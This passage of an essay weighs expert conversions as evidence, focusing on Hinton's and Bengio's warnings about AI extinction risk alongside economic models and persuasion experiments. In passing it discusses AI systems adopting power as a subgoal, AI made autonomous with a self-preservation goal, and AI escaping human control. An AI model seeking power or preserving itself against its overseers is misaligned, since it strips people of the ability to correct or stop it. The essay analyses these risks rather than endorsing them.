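An expert's concern for his reputation can distort when he changes his mind and how strongly he says so. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes investment decisions over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his new information. Later he is too reluctant to change his investments. Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, explains why. Early on, a large change suggests that the manager has learned something valuable, and his reputation doesn't depend on the starting position. After he has made several decisions of his own, a large change is an admission that those decisions were wrong.

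Hinton and Bengio were old-timers on AI capabilities but newcomers on extinction. Bengio had been doing research since 1986 and Hinton for longer, so both had long records to defend on capabilities, and the evidence that overcame their caution was probably strong. On extinction they had almost no record to defend, and newcomers in the model exaggerate. An observer could reasonably take their reversal on capabilities at face value while discounting the strength of their alarm.

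Li herself reached a more favorable conclusion about people who change their minds. In her model, smart experts start out better informed than mediocre ones, and their information may also improve faster. Suppose a smart expert's first opinion is right 70% of the time and the second 90%, while a mediocre expert's first opinion is a coin flip. The smart expert's two opinions will conflict 34% of the time and the mediocre expert's 50%. If everyone reported honestly, a change of mind would therefore be a sign of a mediocre expert.

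But mediocre experts have a reason to hide their changes of mind. Experts who are right from start to finish earn the best reputation, so one with little confidence in his new information may gamble on repeating his first answer. If mediocre experts hide half of their changes, they announce one only 25% of the time, compared with 34% for smart experts, and a change of mind becomes a sign of ability. Li's model depends on the truth coming out soon enough to determine experts' reputations. That condition is doubtful for extinction, where a forecaster may wait decades to learn whether he was right and would gain nothing if he was right that it would happen.

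In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested how people judge consistency. They told students that the letter "e" appeared equally often in two texts, then asked them to estimate the number in each. In one version, other participants then chose between two estimators for a third task, seeing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Of these participants, 75% picked the more consistent estimator.

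The estimators anticipated this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average when someone would be choosing between estimators, and by 54 when nobody would. More consistent estimators were more accurate when nobody was choosing, but this link nearly disappeared when someone was, because poor estimators could also make their second answer match their first.

In another experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, then gave them the average estimate of an earlier group, which was fairly close to the truth. People who had already submitted an estimate used this information less than those who hadn't, and earned less money as a result. Estimating peas is very different from judging AI, and the second experiment had only 54 participants. But a scientist who has publicly called a fear ridiculous has far more to lose by changing his mind than a student who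 has guessed a number of peas.

Public commitment therefore weakens the evidence from non-conversions. If commitment halves an expert's chance of converting, to 5% when the risk is high and 1.5% when the risk is low, an observer needs about 33 non-conversions to cancel one conversion, instead of 16.

### What Hinton and Bengio gave up

Economists use the term costly signal for an act that is hard to fake because someone without the belief it signals would be much less willing to do it. Hinton gave up a position as vice president and engineering fellow when he left Google, but he said in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* that he had decided he should retire at that age anyway. He therefore gave up little by leaving, and his resignation adds hardly anything to what he said. The researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026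 at an earlier stage of their careers are a better test of costly signalling.

How much self-respect Hinton lost by changing his mind is also unclear. According to the headline of Prakash's article, Hinton regrets his life's work, but Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for the *New Yorker*, said on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that he doesn't.

Bengio probably risked more. He was still running a research programme and had to go on working with colleagues who thought he was wrong. He also had to ask whether anyone should build the training method he had been developing. In his essay he admitted that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his research. But he kept his academic position after changing his mind.

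Both men gained attention. Bengio testified before the US Senate that summer, and Hinton appeared on *60 Minutes*. An unknown researcher might exaggerate a danger to get such invitations, but that motive seems weaker for people who already had a Turing Award and could have received plenty of attention by praising AI. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Hinton brave for speaking out. He thought Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what is at stake. Marcus has long criticised Hinton's scientific views, so his compliment is a small piece of testimony against interest. If Marcus is right, Hinton may have reached a correct conclusion for partly mistaken reasons.

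### A physicist who checked for himself

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, changed his mind about climate change in a way others could check. He thought the major temperature studies had systematic flaws, so in 2010 he founded a project with his daughter Elizabeth to redo the analysis. In 2011 the team concluded that global warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were correct. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, Muller (2012) announced a "total turnaround" and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

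Muller had specific doubts, and his team designed the analysis to test them. Critics suspected that growing cities had warmed the thermometers, so the team repeated the calculation with rural stations only. The team used nearly all the available stations, while earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth. To find the cause of the warming, the team compared the temperature curve with solar activity, population growth and several simple mathematical functions, and none fitted as well as carbon dioxide. Muller admitted that a good fit doesn't prove causality. He posted the data and code online and invited readers to find errors.

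He kept some of his old doubts when he changed his mind. Physics Today's *High-profile former climate skeptic* (2012) noted that he still rejected attempts to blame particular weather events, including Hurricane Katrina, on climate change. A convert like this is more believable than one who drops all his doubts at once, since someone who had only switched sides would usually have dropped them all.

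Muller's conversion was less dramatic than it was made to sound. He wrote in the op-ed that the flaws had made him doubt "the very existence of global warming", but he told Earth Island Journal that he had never denied that Earth was getting warmer. The journal attributed the heavy media coverage to his past as an outspoken critic, and noted that most other scientists had reached the same conclusion years before. Scientific American quoted the climate scientist Michael Mann as saying that scientists had known it "for nearly two decades". Mann also enjoyed the irony that the Koch brothers, whom he called the greatest funders of climate change denial, had helped pay for the study.

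Muller's conversion in 2012 should have greatly changed the views of people who distrusted climate scientists for the reasons he had given. People who already trusted the scientists learned little from it except that one more analysis agreed. For both groups, the analysis was better evidence than Muller's change of mind. Anyone who waited for a prominent critic to convert before accepting the scientists' conclusions would also have been wrong for years, while the scientists with stable views were right.

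Hinton and Bengio had no comparable analysis of extinction risk. Bengio came closest on capabilities, because other researchers could check his published doubts about deliberate reasoning by trying GPT-4. But neither man had listed specific doubts about losing control of AI that an experiment then removed, and neither had data on the question that a critic could download and reanalyze.

### Russell and the sceptics who held steady

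Stuart Russell published his worries about AI in *Human Compatible* three years before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have been a reaction to the chatbot. He also had a reason to want AI to succeed, since he estimated in the same book that it could be worth 14 quadrillion dollars, a figure Bengio's essay cites.

As with any stable view, an outsider can't tell how much evidence it would take to change Russell's. He also has a book to defend. If he would have stayed worried whatever happened after 2019, his continued worry adds nothing to what he had already written.

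The same is true of LeCun, who saw what Hinton and Bengio saw and did not change his mind. He may have judged the new systems more soberly than they did, or he may have been protecting his public position. An observer who attributes LeCun's consistency to stubbornness should be ready to say the same of Russell's, unless she can find a relevant difference in their records. The most useful evidence would be a prediction by either man that could have proved him wrong.

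Hinton's career is a reason not to prefer converts as a rule. Rothman explained Hinton's importance on WNYC by saying that he kept believing in neural networks and has "ultimately been proven right". Hinton's authority therefore comes largely from decades of refusing to change his mind. People who trust his conversion because of that record are already giving weight to a long-held view, so they have no good reason to ignore Russell's.

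Bengio's change of mind supports Russell in one respect, because a capable reader who had set the argument aside for four years later accepted it. But counting Russell's long-held worry and Bengio's change of mind as two separate pieces of evidence partly counts the same argument twice.

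## Once an expert's reasons are public, does the expert's name still count?

Hinton and Bengio have both published their reasons. A reader who has gone through them might wonder whether she should worry more because they came from Turing laureates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before ChatGPT, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that an expert's name mostly stops mattering once you have the expert's arguments.

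### How an argument can replace its author

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each assert something surprising about rocks without explaining it. A listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener understands the cases, the geologist's claim should now seem only slightly more likely, if at all. Equal credentials don't cancel a difference in arguments in the same way. If two equally qualified speakers argue about physics, and one argument is good while the other is full of gaps, the good one is still much more convincing.

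The explanation is a causal chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist. Experts come across those arguments, and the arguments change their minds. An outsider who knows only what an expert believes has to work backwards, from the belief to the arguments that probably caused it, and from those to the truth. An outsider who has the arguments in front of her can leave the expert out, because the truth affected his opinion only through them. In symbols:

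P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second irrelevant to the question. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should say 90%, whether or not she knows it is night.

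The philosopher Brian Weatherson gives an example from polls in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009). In the 2008 election, voters in Massachusetts were much more likely than voters in Alabama to choose Barack Obama, but pro-choice voters in the two states supported him at roughly the same rate, a little under two to one. Once a pollster knows that a voter is pro-choice, also knowing the voter's state doesn't help predict their vote.

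Researchers could in principle test Yudkowsky's claim the same way, by collecting arguments that readers found equally convincing and checking whether the ones from eminent people turned out to be right more often. Nobody can do this for extinction, so the claim depends on whether the truth affects the expert's opinion only through arguments that the reader can inspect.

### What a reader can't see on the page

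Yudkowsky accepts that the expert's name still counts a little, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, he would trust it slightly more coming from Jaynes. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra mattered more than Jaynes's reputation.

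A commenter on the post raised the bigger problem that the arguments people present are often "only a small fraction" of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still rely too much on authority when they could partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that an amateur who checks them herself will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

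Yudkowsky's advice suits the case for extinction risk better than it suits climate science. The case is fairly short, mostly in plain words, and based on far less data, so a patient reader can get through most of it. But checking an argument is much harder than reading it, and a single flaw can be enough to make the argument fail.

Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weak evidence that it has none. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on when to distrust clever arguments, gives the example of Bostrom's simulation argument, which concludes that people may well be living in a computer simulation. Even very smart people don't fully accept it, although they can't give a coherent argument against it, and the essay praises them for this.

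Sometimes an argument has a flaw that nobody has written about yet. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, early arguments that AI would improve explosively fast had significant gaps. Several people became more sympathetic to slower scenarios only after other writers published the case for them. In 2005, a reader or an expert could have checked every sentence of the early arguments and still missed the gaps.

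The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, explains why other people's verdicts matter even to someone who has the same evidence. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to her colleagues separately, so that they don't influence one another, and they all say it is unsound. They are wrong, but she can't be certain of that, so she should become less confident, because their verdicts are evidence about whether she has judged the proof correctly. In 2005 Kelly had doubted that an opinion could add much for someone who already had all the evidence behind it, but he later changed his mind.

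The same reasoning applies when an expert accepts an argument. Suppose half the technical arguments that convince a layperson contain a hidden flaw, and an expert accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. If the expert accepts one of these arguments, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 75%. For a more skilled reader, perhaps only 5% of the arguments that convince her are flawed, so the expert's acceptance raises the chance from 95% to about 98%. Yudkowsky's equation describes a reader who never makes mistakes, and the more mistakes a real reader makes, the more the expert's name should count.

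Who accepts the argument also matters. People rarely reject arguments they came up with themselves, so Hinton's confidence in his own reasoning is weaker evidence about hidden flaws than the judgment of a capable person who looked for them. Bengio is probably the best example of such a person. He wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023 partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and in it he repeats Hinton's point about copies sharing what they learn.

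Weatherson argues that a person's judgment doesn't replace the evidence she based it on. If it did, her next judgment, based on the first, would replace that one too, and so on until she had no evidence left. He is mostly discussing people's own judgments, but readers who skip the arguments because experts have already judged them face a similar problem.

Kelly gives the example of two equally able people whose evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim. Both misread the evidence, and one becomes 70% confident and the other 90%. If they simply average their opinions, they both end up 80% confident without good reason. Hinton and Bengio could have reinforced each other's mistakes in this way, and an observer who considers only their names would never find out.

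Averaging is reasonable for someone who can't assess the arguments at all. In Kelly's example, an outsider knows only that two equally well-informed people give probabilities of 20% and 80%, and she can hardly do better than 50%. Most readers of Hinton can judge some steps of his argument but not others, so they should rely on his name more for the steps they can't judge.

### Hinton's argument, one step at a time

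Hinton's name adds least to the claim that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, because a layperson can follow the explanation and would find it just as convincing from an unknown graduate student.

Hinton's name adds most to the claim that backpropagation may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. A reader can understand how the algorithm works and still have no idea whether this claim is true. Hinton spent years trying to build brain-like alternatives, and he probably has a sense of why they fail that he couldn't fit into a lecture. The invented figures above, in which an expert's acceptance raises a layperson's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75%, seem about right here.

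They may even be a little generous. Neuroscientists also study how the brain learns, and they haven't answered the question. Hinton's intuition is still worth more than a layperson's, but he had the opposite intuition in 2017, when he already had most of his present experience.

A reader could take Hinton's word on both points and still have no reason to think that machines would seek control. If the copies of a translation program pooled everything they learned, and backpropagation worked better than the brain, the result would be a superb translator, but it would not follow that the program had a goal of gaining power. Hinton needs his separate argument that AI systems will adopt power as a subgoal to support that conclusion.

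The subgoal argument is easy to follow but hard to check, because it is unclear whether training produces systems that pursue goals persistently enough to seek power. Hinton's knowledge of training is relevant to that question, but he took the question up late. If he is only 1.2 times as likely to accept a sound version of the argument as a flawed one, his acceptance raises a reader's probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 55%.

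The reader therefore gets the least help on the step that matters most for extinction. She can't settle it by reading the arguments, and Hinton's endorsement adds little. Experiments on whether AI systems try to gain power when their task doesn't require it would be better evidence than either.

His observation that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones doesn't depend on expertise in neural networks, and a biologist could probably give better examples of it.

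An expert's track record helps when it covers the question being asked. Kelly points out that a forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence in the same way that litmus paper turning red is. If it rains on 80% of the days for which she predicts it, people know how far to trust her. Hinton has a long record of judging which kinds of neural network will work, but no record of predicting how machines smarter than people will behave.

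### Where Bengio's authority runs out

In the FAQ, Bengio broke the route to catastrophe into four statements and invited people, especially those with relevant expertise, to estimate the probability of each. All four assume that regulation stays roughly as it is. He defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
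- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

He combines the probabilities like this:

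risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, calculated as 1 minus the chance that neither does, assuming the two are independent. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

Suppose a reader puts A at 50%, B at 50%, C at 40% and D at 80%. The chance of B or C is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. The 7% covers more than extinction, since Bengio's catastrophes include severe damage to human rights and democracy. The table shows how the 7% changes if an expert persuades the reader to move one estimate by 25 percentage points in the worrying direction.

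| Estimate that changes | Risk becomes | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| A, from 50% to 75% | 10.5% | Machine-learning researchers |
| B, from 50% to 75% | 8.5% | Historians, criminologists, terrorism researchers |
| C, from 40% to 65% | 8.25% | AI safety researchers |
| D, from 80% to 55% | 15.75% | Specialists in cybersecurity, disease control and defence |

Bengio is a leading authority on A, but even there his numbers are rough. He estimated 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI with 95% confidence in the FAQ, but with 90% confidence in his August essay. A also includes a claim about cost, which partly depends on the price of chips.

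He has no special authority on B. He supports it with the history of genocide and war, and with Chaos-GPT, a program that someone instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. C is closer to his field, and a layperson would struggle to check his statement that more than a decade of alignment research has produced little reassurance. But he had only recently started reading that research seriously.

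D has the largest effect in this example, and Bengio's expertise is least relevant to it. He argues that society built its defences against humans, so they may not hold against a stronger intelligence. A reader can weigh this sensible point without knowing who made it. Bengio seems to agree that his authority is limited. He wrote that the poll "requires background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI", and addressed it to policy experts too.

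D matters most here partly because the reader started out thinking the defences would probably hold. If she had put A at 10%, raising it by 25 points to 35% would have multiplied the risk by 3.5. Bengio's authority on A can therefore greatly change the estimate of someone who thought superhuman AI was far away, but it can at most double the estimate of someone who already put A at 50%.

C matters little to anyone who is sure that people will misuse the technology. If B is 95%, raising C from 0% to 100% only raises the middle factor from 95% to 100%. The formula therefore makes the long dispute about whether AI would escape control on its own look almost irrelevant. This is probably a weakness, because the formula uses the same value of D for both cases, and defences that stop a criminal with a powerful AI might fail against an AI acting by itself.

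Bengio recommends averaging people's estimates of the whole product, rather than working around limited expertise by asking machine-learning researchers about A and security specialists about D, then multiplying their answers. The difference can be large. Suppose B or C is certain, and one person gives 90% to A and 90% to the defences failing, while another gives 10% to each. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but multiplying their average answers gives 25%.

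The two answers can go together like this because both may depend on how suddenly AI improves. Bengio worries most that someone will find a better algorithm and scale it up, causing a major jump in intelligence before society can adapt. The likelihood of such a jump is a machine learning question, so his authority does cover a small part of D.

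## Do audiences find converts more persuasive?

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops before he changed his mind. In 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that his old objections were myths. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) used video of that speech to test whether a convert is more persuasive than an ordinary advocate. The paper describes its experiment as the first test of how conversion messages affect attitudes to controversial science. Like Hinton and Bengio, Lynas publicly changed his mind about a technology whose risks most people can't assess, although he became less worried and they became more worried.

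### Three versions of one speech

In the spring of 2017, 727 US adults each watched one of three clips online. In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas argued for GM crops. He said that they need less insecticide, that they earn farmers in poorer countries billions of dollars, that farmers in India and Brazil wanted them enough to use pirated versions, and that genetic modification is safer and more precise than ordinary breeding. In the second clip, which was about as long, he described his earlier beliefs on these four points and then made the same case. The third clip ran for more than three minutes and also explained how he had changed his mind. He had realised that his campaign against GM crops was anti-science, while his climate campaigning relied on science, and this conflict led him to read more of the research.

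Participants then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. Lyons and colleagues put the answers on a common scale and averaged them. Participants also used seven-point scales to rate Lynas's credibility and the strength of each of his four arguments.

Both conversion clips raised the rated strength of the arguments by 0.28 points compared with plain advocacy. Neither had a statistically significant effect on Lynas's credibility. Lyons and colleagues divided the effect on attitudes into separate routes. A participant who rated the arguments one point higher was also 0.53 units more favourable to GM food, so a rise of 0.28 points accounts for a shift of about 0.15 units. The table gives the results for both clips, with the total effect calculated as the sum of the routes.

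| Compared with plain advocacy | Conversion mentioned | Conversion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated argument strength (points) | +0.276 | +0.277 |
| Rated credibility (points) | +0.018 | +0.129 |
| Attitude shift through argument strength | +0.146 | +0.147 |
| Attitude shift through credibility | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| Remaining attitude shift | −0.063 | −0.024 |
| Total attitude shift | +0.084 | +0.129 |

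The larger total amounts to about a quarter of a point on the seven-point question about eating GM crops. The main analysis covered 597 people, or roughly 200 per clip, and with groups of that size chance can easily produce differences of up to about 0.15. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Lynas's conversion changed how people judged his arguments, but weak evidence that it changed their overall attitude to GM food.

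The longer explanation made no detectable difference. *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release about the experiment, also reports that the basic and more elaborate conversion messages had the same impact. Only the third clip gave Lynas's reasons for converting. That made it much more informative than the second for judging whether he converted for good reasons, but participants apparently made little use of the reasons he gave.

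### Was it the conversion that worked?

Lyons and colleagues concluded that conversion messages work through strong arguments, not costly signals. But their experiment didn't separate the conversion from the way Lynas presented his case. In both conversion clips he raised objections to GM crops and rejected them, while in the advocacy clip he left them out. Earlier research they cite found that speakers who raise and answer objections are more persuasive than those who give only one side. The experiment had no clip of someone who had always favoured GM crops answering the same objections, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.28 points came from the change of mind.

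The comparison also had a problem in the other direction. When Lyons and colleagues asked whether the speaker had changed his mind, 92% and 91% of the people who saw the two conversion clips said yes, but so did 54% of those who saw plain advocacy. Some may have already known about Lynas, and others may have guessed from the introduction, which presented him as the author of two books on climate change. If believing that he had converted persuades people, the experiment underestimated the effect, because over half of the comparison group believed it too.

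The finding about credibility is less certain than it sounds. The explained conversion raised credibility by 0.13 points, give or take about 0.22, so the true gain could be a third of a point. The finding about argument strength may partly reflect participants' views on GM food, which they gave before they rated the arguments. One of the ratings was whether an argument had helped them "feel confident about GM crops", and people who had already become more favourable would probably have given higher marks for that reason.

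People rated the same four arguments more highly when Lynas presented them as a convert. That complicates Yudkowsky's advice to judge an argument and mostly forget who made it. The higher ratings may have been partly reasonable, since a case that answers objections is more complete. But if the conversion story also made the arguments seem better, a reader who believes she is judging only Hinton's reasons may be giving them extra weight because he changed his mind. She would then count his change of mind twice if she also treated it as separate evidence.

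### Speakers who say the unexpected

In the 1970s, psychologists studied the broader question of what happens when a speaker takes a position that his background or audience makes unlikely. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) summarise the usual finding that people expect speakers to argue for their own interests and trust them more when they don't.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published a well-known experiment on this in 1978. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), describes the procedure. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick clean-up. Some participants read that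 he had previously been connected with industry, others that he had been connected with environmental groups. His audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The experimenters could therefore give participants two reasons to distrust the same speech. A lawyer with an environmental background might sincerely believe what he said but have a distorted view of the facts, which they called a knowledge bias. A lawyer speaking to environmentalists might be telling them what they wanted to hear, which they called a reporting bias. Participants with reason to suspect a knowledge bias found the lawyer sincere but less persuasive. Those with reason to suspect a reporting bias found him both insincere and less persuasive. He was more persuasive when his background or audience gave him a reason to say the opposite.

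People would expect Hinton to defend his own field and to speak carefully about his employer's products. His announcement in May 2023 went against both expectations, and his resignation removed the reason for the second. The theory that speakers persuade more when they defy expectations also predicts that Hinton's warnings will persuade audiences less now that they know him as a campaigner.

In 1973, Donald Dutton tested something even closer to a resignation. His paper's title refers to the "increased communicator credibility" that comes from abandoning a career. According to Lyons and colleagues, speakers who had given up a comfortable position won more trust from Dutton's audiences, and changed their opinions more, than speakers who repeated their organisation's line. This conflicts with the result for Lynas, where credibility made little difference. One possible reason is that Lynas explained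 his change of belief in the clips but said little about what he had lost by it, while Dutton's speakers had visibly given something up.

*The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) compared converts with people who had held the same view all their lives. Participants received a message against alcohol from either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. In the pair of conditions with identical wording, participants rated the former alcoholic, his message and its persuasiveness more highly. His ratings were higher still when he spoke in the first person.

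The experiment can't show whether people value the change of mind or the experience behind it, because a former alcoholic knows things about drinking that a teetotaller doesn't. Hinton and Bengio knew a great deal about neural networks, but neither they nor Russell nor anyone else had experience of losing control of one. An audience that treats Hinton and Bengio like former alcoholics is crediting them with experience they don't have.

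Levine and Valle also varied how much the former alcoholic used to drink. In some conditions he had drunk about as much at a similar time of life as the participant did now, and in others he had drunk far more. Participants rated the heavier drinker more favorably, though his story was probably less relevant to their own habits. If people generally respond this way, converts have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they held their old views. Muller's op-ed, which made his earlier doubts about global warming sound greater than they had been, may have benefited from this tendency.

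### Do people check a convert's arguments more carefully?

Lyons and colleagues think an unexpected message makes people examine the arguments instead of relying on who is speaking. They infer this from ratings of argument strength, but didn't test whether people understood or remembered the arguments. Wood tested this in her thesis and found the opposite.

Her participants, all female psychology students, read an interview in which a student named Jim spoke for or against unlimited freedom of speech. They then read a second interview in which he took a position on restricting pornography on campus. A separate group, who read only the first interview, had clear expectations about the second. On a 15-point scale, they rated his likelihood of taking the position that matched his views on free speech at about 12 on average, and the opposite position at about 4.

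When Jim took the unexpected position, participants saw him as less biased and thought factual evidence had influenced him more. But they remembered fewer of his arguments than participants who knew nothing about his background. Wood's explanation is that the first group assumed the facts must have led Jim to his position, since his background couldn't explain it, and so felt less need to examine the facts themselves.

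Eagly and Chaiken found in 1975 that people remembered more of an unexpected speaker's arguments. Wood suggested that her own results differed because of the topics. The earlier experiment was about venereal disease and the future job market for graduates, which students had good reason to care about, while her participants rated the pornography issue as neither important nor unimportant. If she is right, an unexpected warning about AI would make people who already care about the subject read more closely, and would encourage everyone else to take the expert's word for it. The second group is probably larger, and it most needs to check whether the expert's knowledge covers the claim.

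### When changing your mind backfires

Reich and Tormala (2013), in *When contradictions foster persuasion*, ran a series of experiments to find out when a change of opinion helps a speaker persuade. A person who had changed his opinion could be more persuasive than someone who gave a single message, or even someone who gave the same opinion repeatedly. The settings included medical decisions, university policies and real consumer choices, according to Taly Reich's dissertation, *The upside of evaluative inconsistency* (2014).

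The advantage appeared only when the new opinion came with strong arguments, the audience trusted the speaker, and the same person had held both the old and new opinions. Otherwise it disappeared or became a disadvantage. Reich and Tormala think people ask why the speaker changed his mind. They conclude that he learned something or thought harder if his arguments are good and they trust him, and otherwise look for a less flattering explanation.

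This could lead two audiences to see the same conversion very differently. Someone who already trusts Bengio would take his reversal as a sign that he had thought carefully, while someone who suspects that AI researchers exaggerate to get attention could take it as confirmation of that suspicion. The requirement that one person hold both opinions also suggests that Bengio's change of mind would help his case in a way that a disagreement between him and LeCun would not, even if the audience heard the same two opinions.

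The Lynas experiment partly tests this explanation, because Lyons and colleagues asked participants whether Lynas had gathered new information, how thoughtful he was, and whether others had manipulated him. The conversion clips barely changed the answers, and the answers didn't account for any effect on attitudes. But answers to the three questions weren't closely correlated, which made them a weak combined measure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

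### Researchers who admit mistakes

A scientist who converts also has to admit that his earlier judgment was poor, and many scientists fear that this will damage their reputation. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested this fear in two experiments with German-speaking participants. In the first, 337 people read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr. Romberg, about one of his old studies. He said either that he now doubted the findings because the study had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had none. Readers thought the self-critical Romberg was more honest and well-meaning, but not significantly more expert, and they didn't expect his future research to be more credible.

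That comparison did not show whether self-criticism had raised his standing or certainty had lowered it. In the second experiment, Altenmüller and colleagues added a version in which the researcher said nothing about doubts. The table gives average ratings on six-point scales from the 288 people in this part of the analysis.

| Rating | Denied any doubt | Said nothing about doubt | Admitted doubt |
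|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |
| Willingness to engage with the research | 3.42 | 3.90 | 3.92 |

The researcher who admitted doubt did no better than the one who didn't mention any, as none of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. The researcher who called his findings definite did worse on every measure. Bengio's admission of error therefore probably did little harm to his public standing, but it may not have helped much either.

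Two things limit this comparison. The researcher in Altenmüller and colleagues' paper only expressed doubts about one study, while Bengio said he had been wrong about the direction of his field. Altenmüller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest but less expert. If people respond to Bengio as they did to the blogger, they will believe he means what he says but trust his judgment less, which would be a sensible reaction to someone who had overlooked a problem for years.

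Altenmüller and colleagues found clearer benefits when a researcher promised to change how he worked. In another part of the second experiment, an invented psychologist was interviewed about adopting reforms such as sharing his data. People rated the credibility of his future research at 4.31 on average when he said he would adopt them, 3.46 when he said he wouldn't, and 3.76 when he was undecided. By this measure, Bengio may have gained more trust by moving to safety research and founding LawZero than by saying he had been wrong, although the psychologist gained credibility just by promising to change.

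### A less expert source can persuade more

Americans generally expect Republican politicians to play down climate change. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) used a survey experiment to compare how persuasive different partisan sources were when they corrected false claims. Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were the most persuasive, and UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reports that they did better than scientists regardless of the audience's party.

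Benegal and Scruggs offered a possible explanation in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), a political science blog article. They pointed out that the position is rare among Republicans and may end their careers. Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change. They also thought that such politicians may attract more attention. In that case, part of the effect outside the laboratory would come from more people hearing the message, not from each listener finding it more convincing.

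*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports less success with this approach. An unlikely spokesman may therefore not change many minds about AI.

A climate scientist knows far more about the climate than a typical politician, so a listener who cared only about expertise should have found the scientist more convincing. But a listener who suspects that climate scientists are partisan would expect them to say the same thing whether or not it was true, so she may be right, given that suspicion, to learn more from a Republican. Whether she reacted well depends on whether her suspicion is justified, and a survey of how much she changed her mind can't establish that.

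### Persuaded, but by the right amount?

These experiments all compare how far different messages move people, but none compares that movement with how far people should have moved.

In the earlier invented example, one conversion should raise an observer's estimate from 5% to about 15%. If one listener moved to 8% and another to 40%, the first would have moved too little and the second too much, and the second would be further from the right answer. An experimenter would still count both as persuaded and conclude that the message had worked better on the second.

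To measure whether people overreact to a conversion, an experimenter would have to ask them how probable a claim is before and after they hear about it, and know how much their answers should change. For example, she could tell participants how often advisers change their minds when a claim is true and when it is false, then reveal that one adviser has changed their mind. She could also say how many advisers looked at the same evidence and kept their view. Participants who ignored those advisers would overreact to the conversion even if they judged the conversion itself correctly.

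There are hints in three of the experiments that audiences respond to the outline of a conversion without looking closely at what it was based on. Participants learned much more about Lynas's reasons from the third clip than from the second, but the extra information had no visible effect on them. Levine and Valle's participants preferred the former alcoholic with the more dramatic past, and Wood's remembered less of what an unexpected speaker said. Altenmüller and colleagues' participants responded more reasonably, trusting a scientist less when he denied all doubt about an old study.

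None of these experiments used a message about extinction risk, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. In the Lynas experiment, only 8% of participants said they knew a lot about GM crops, and 19% considered the issue very or extremely important. Many people who heard Hinton's warning in 2023 probably also didn't know a lot about AI risk or consider it very important. Lyons said in the Annenberg press release that the study had made him more optimistic about changing minds on issues that "haven't been totally polluted by ideology". It may have been easier to change minds about AI risk in 2023 than it will be if the issue becomes partisan.

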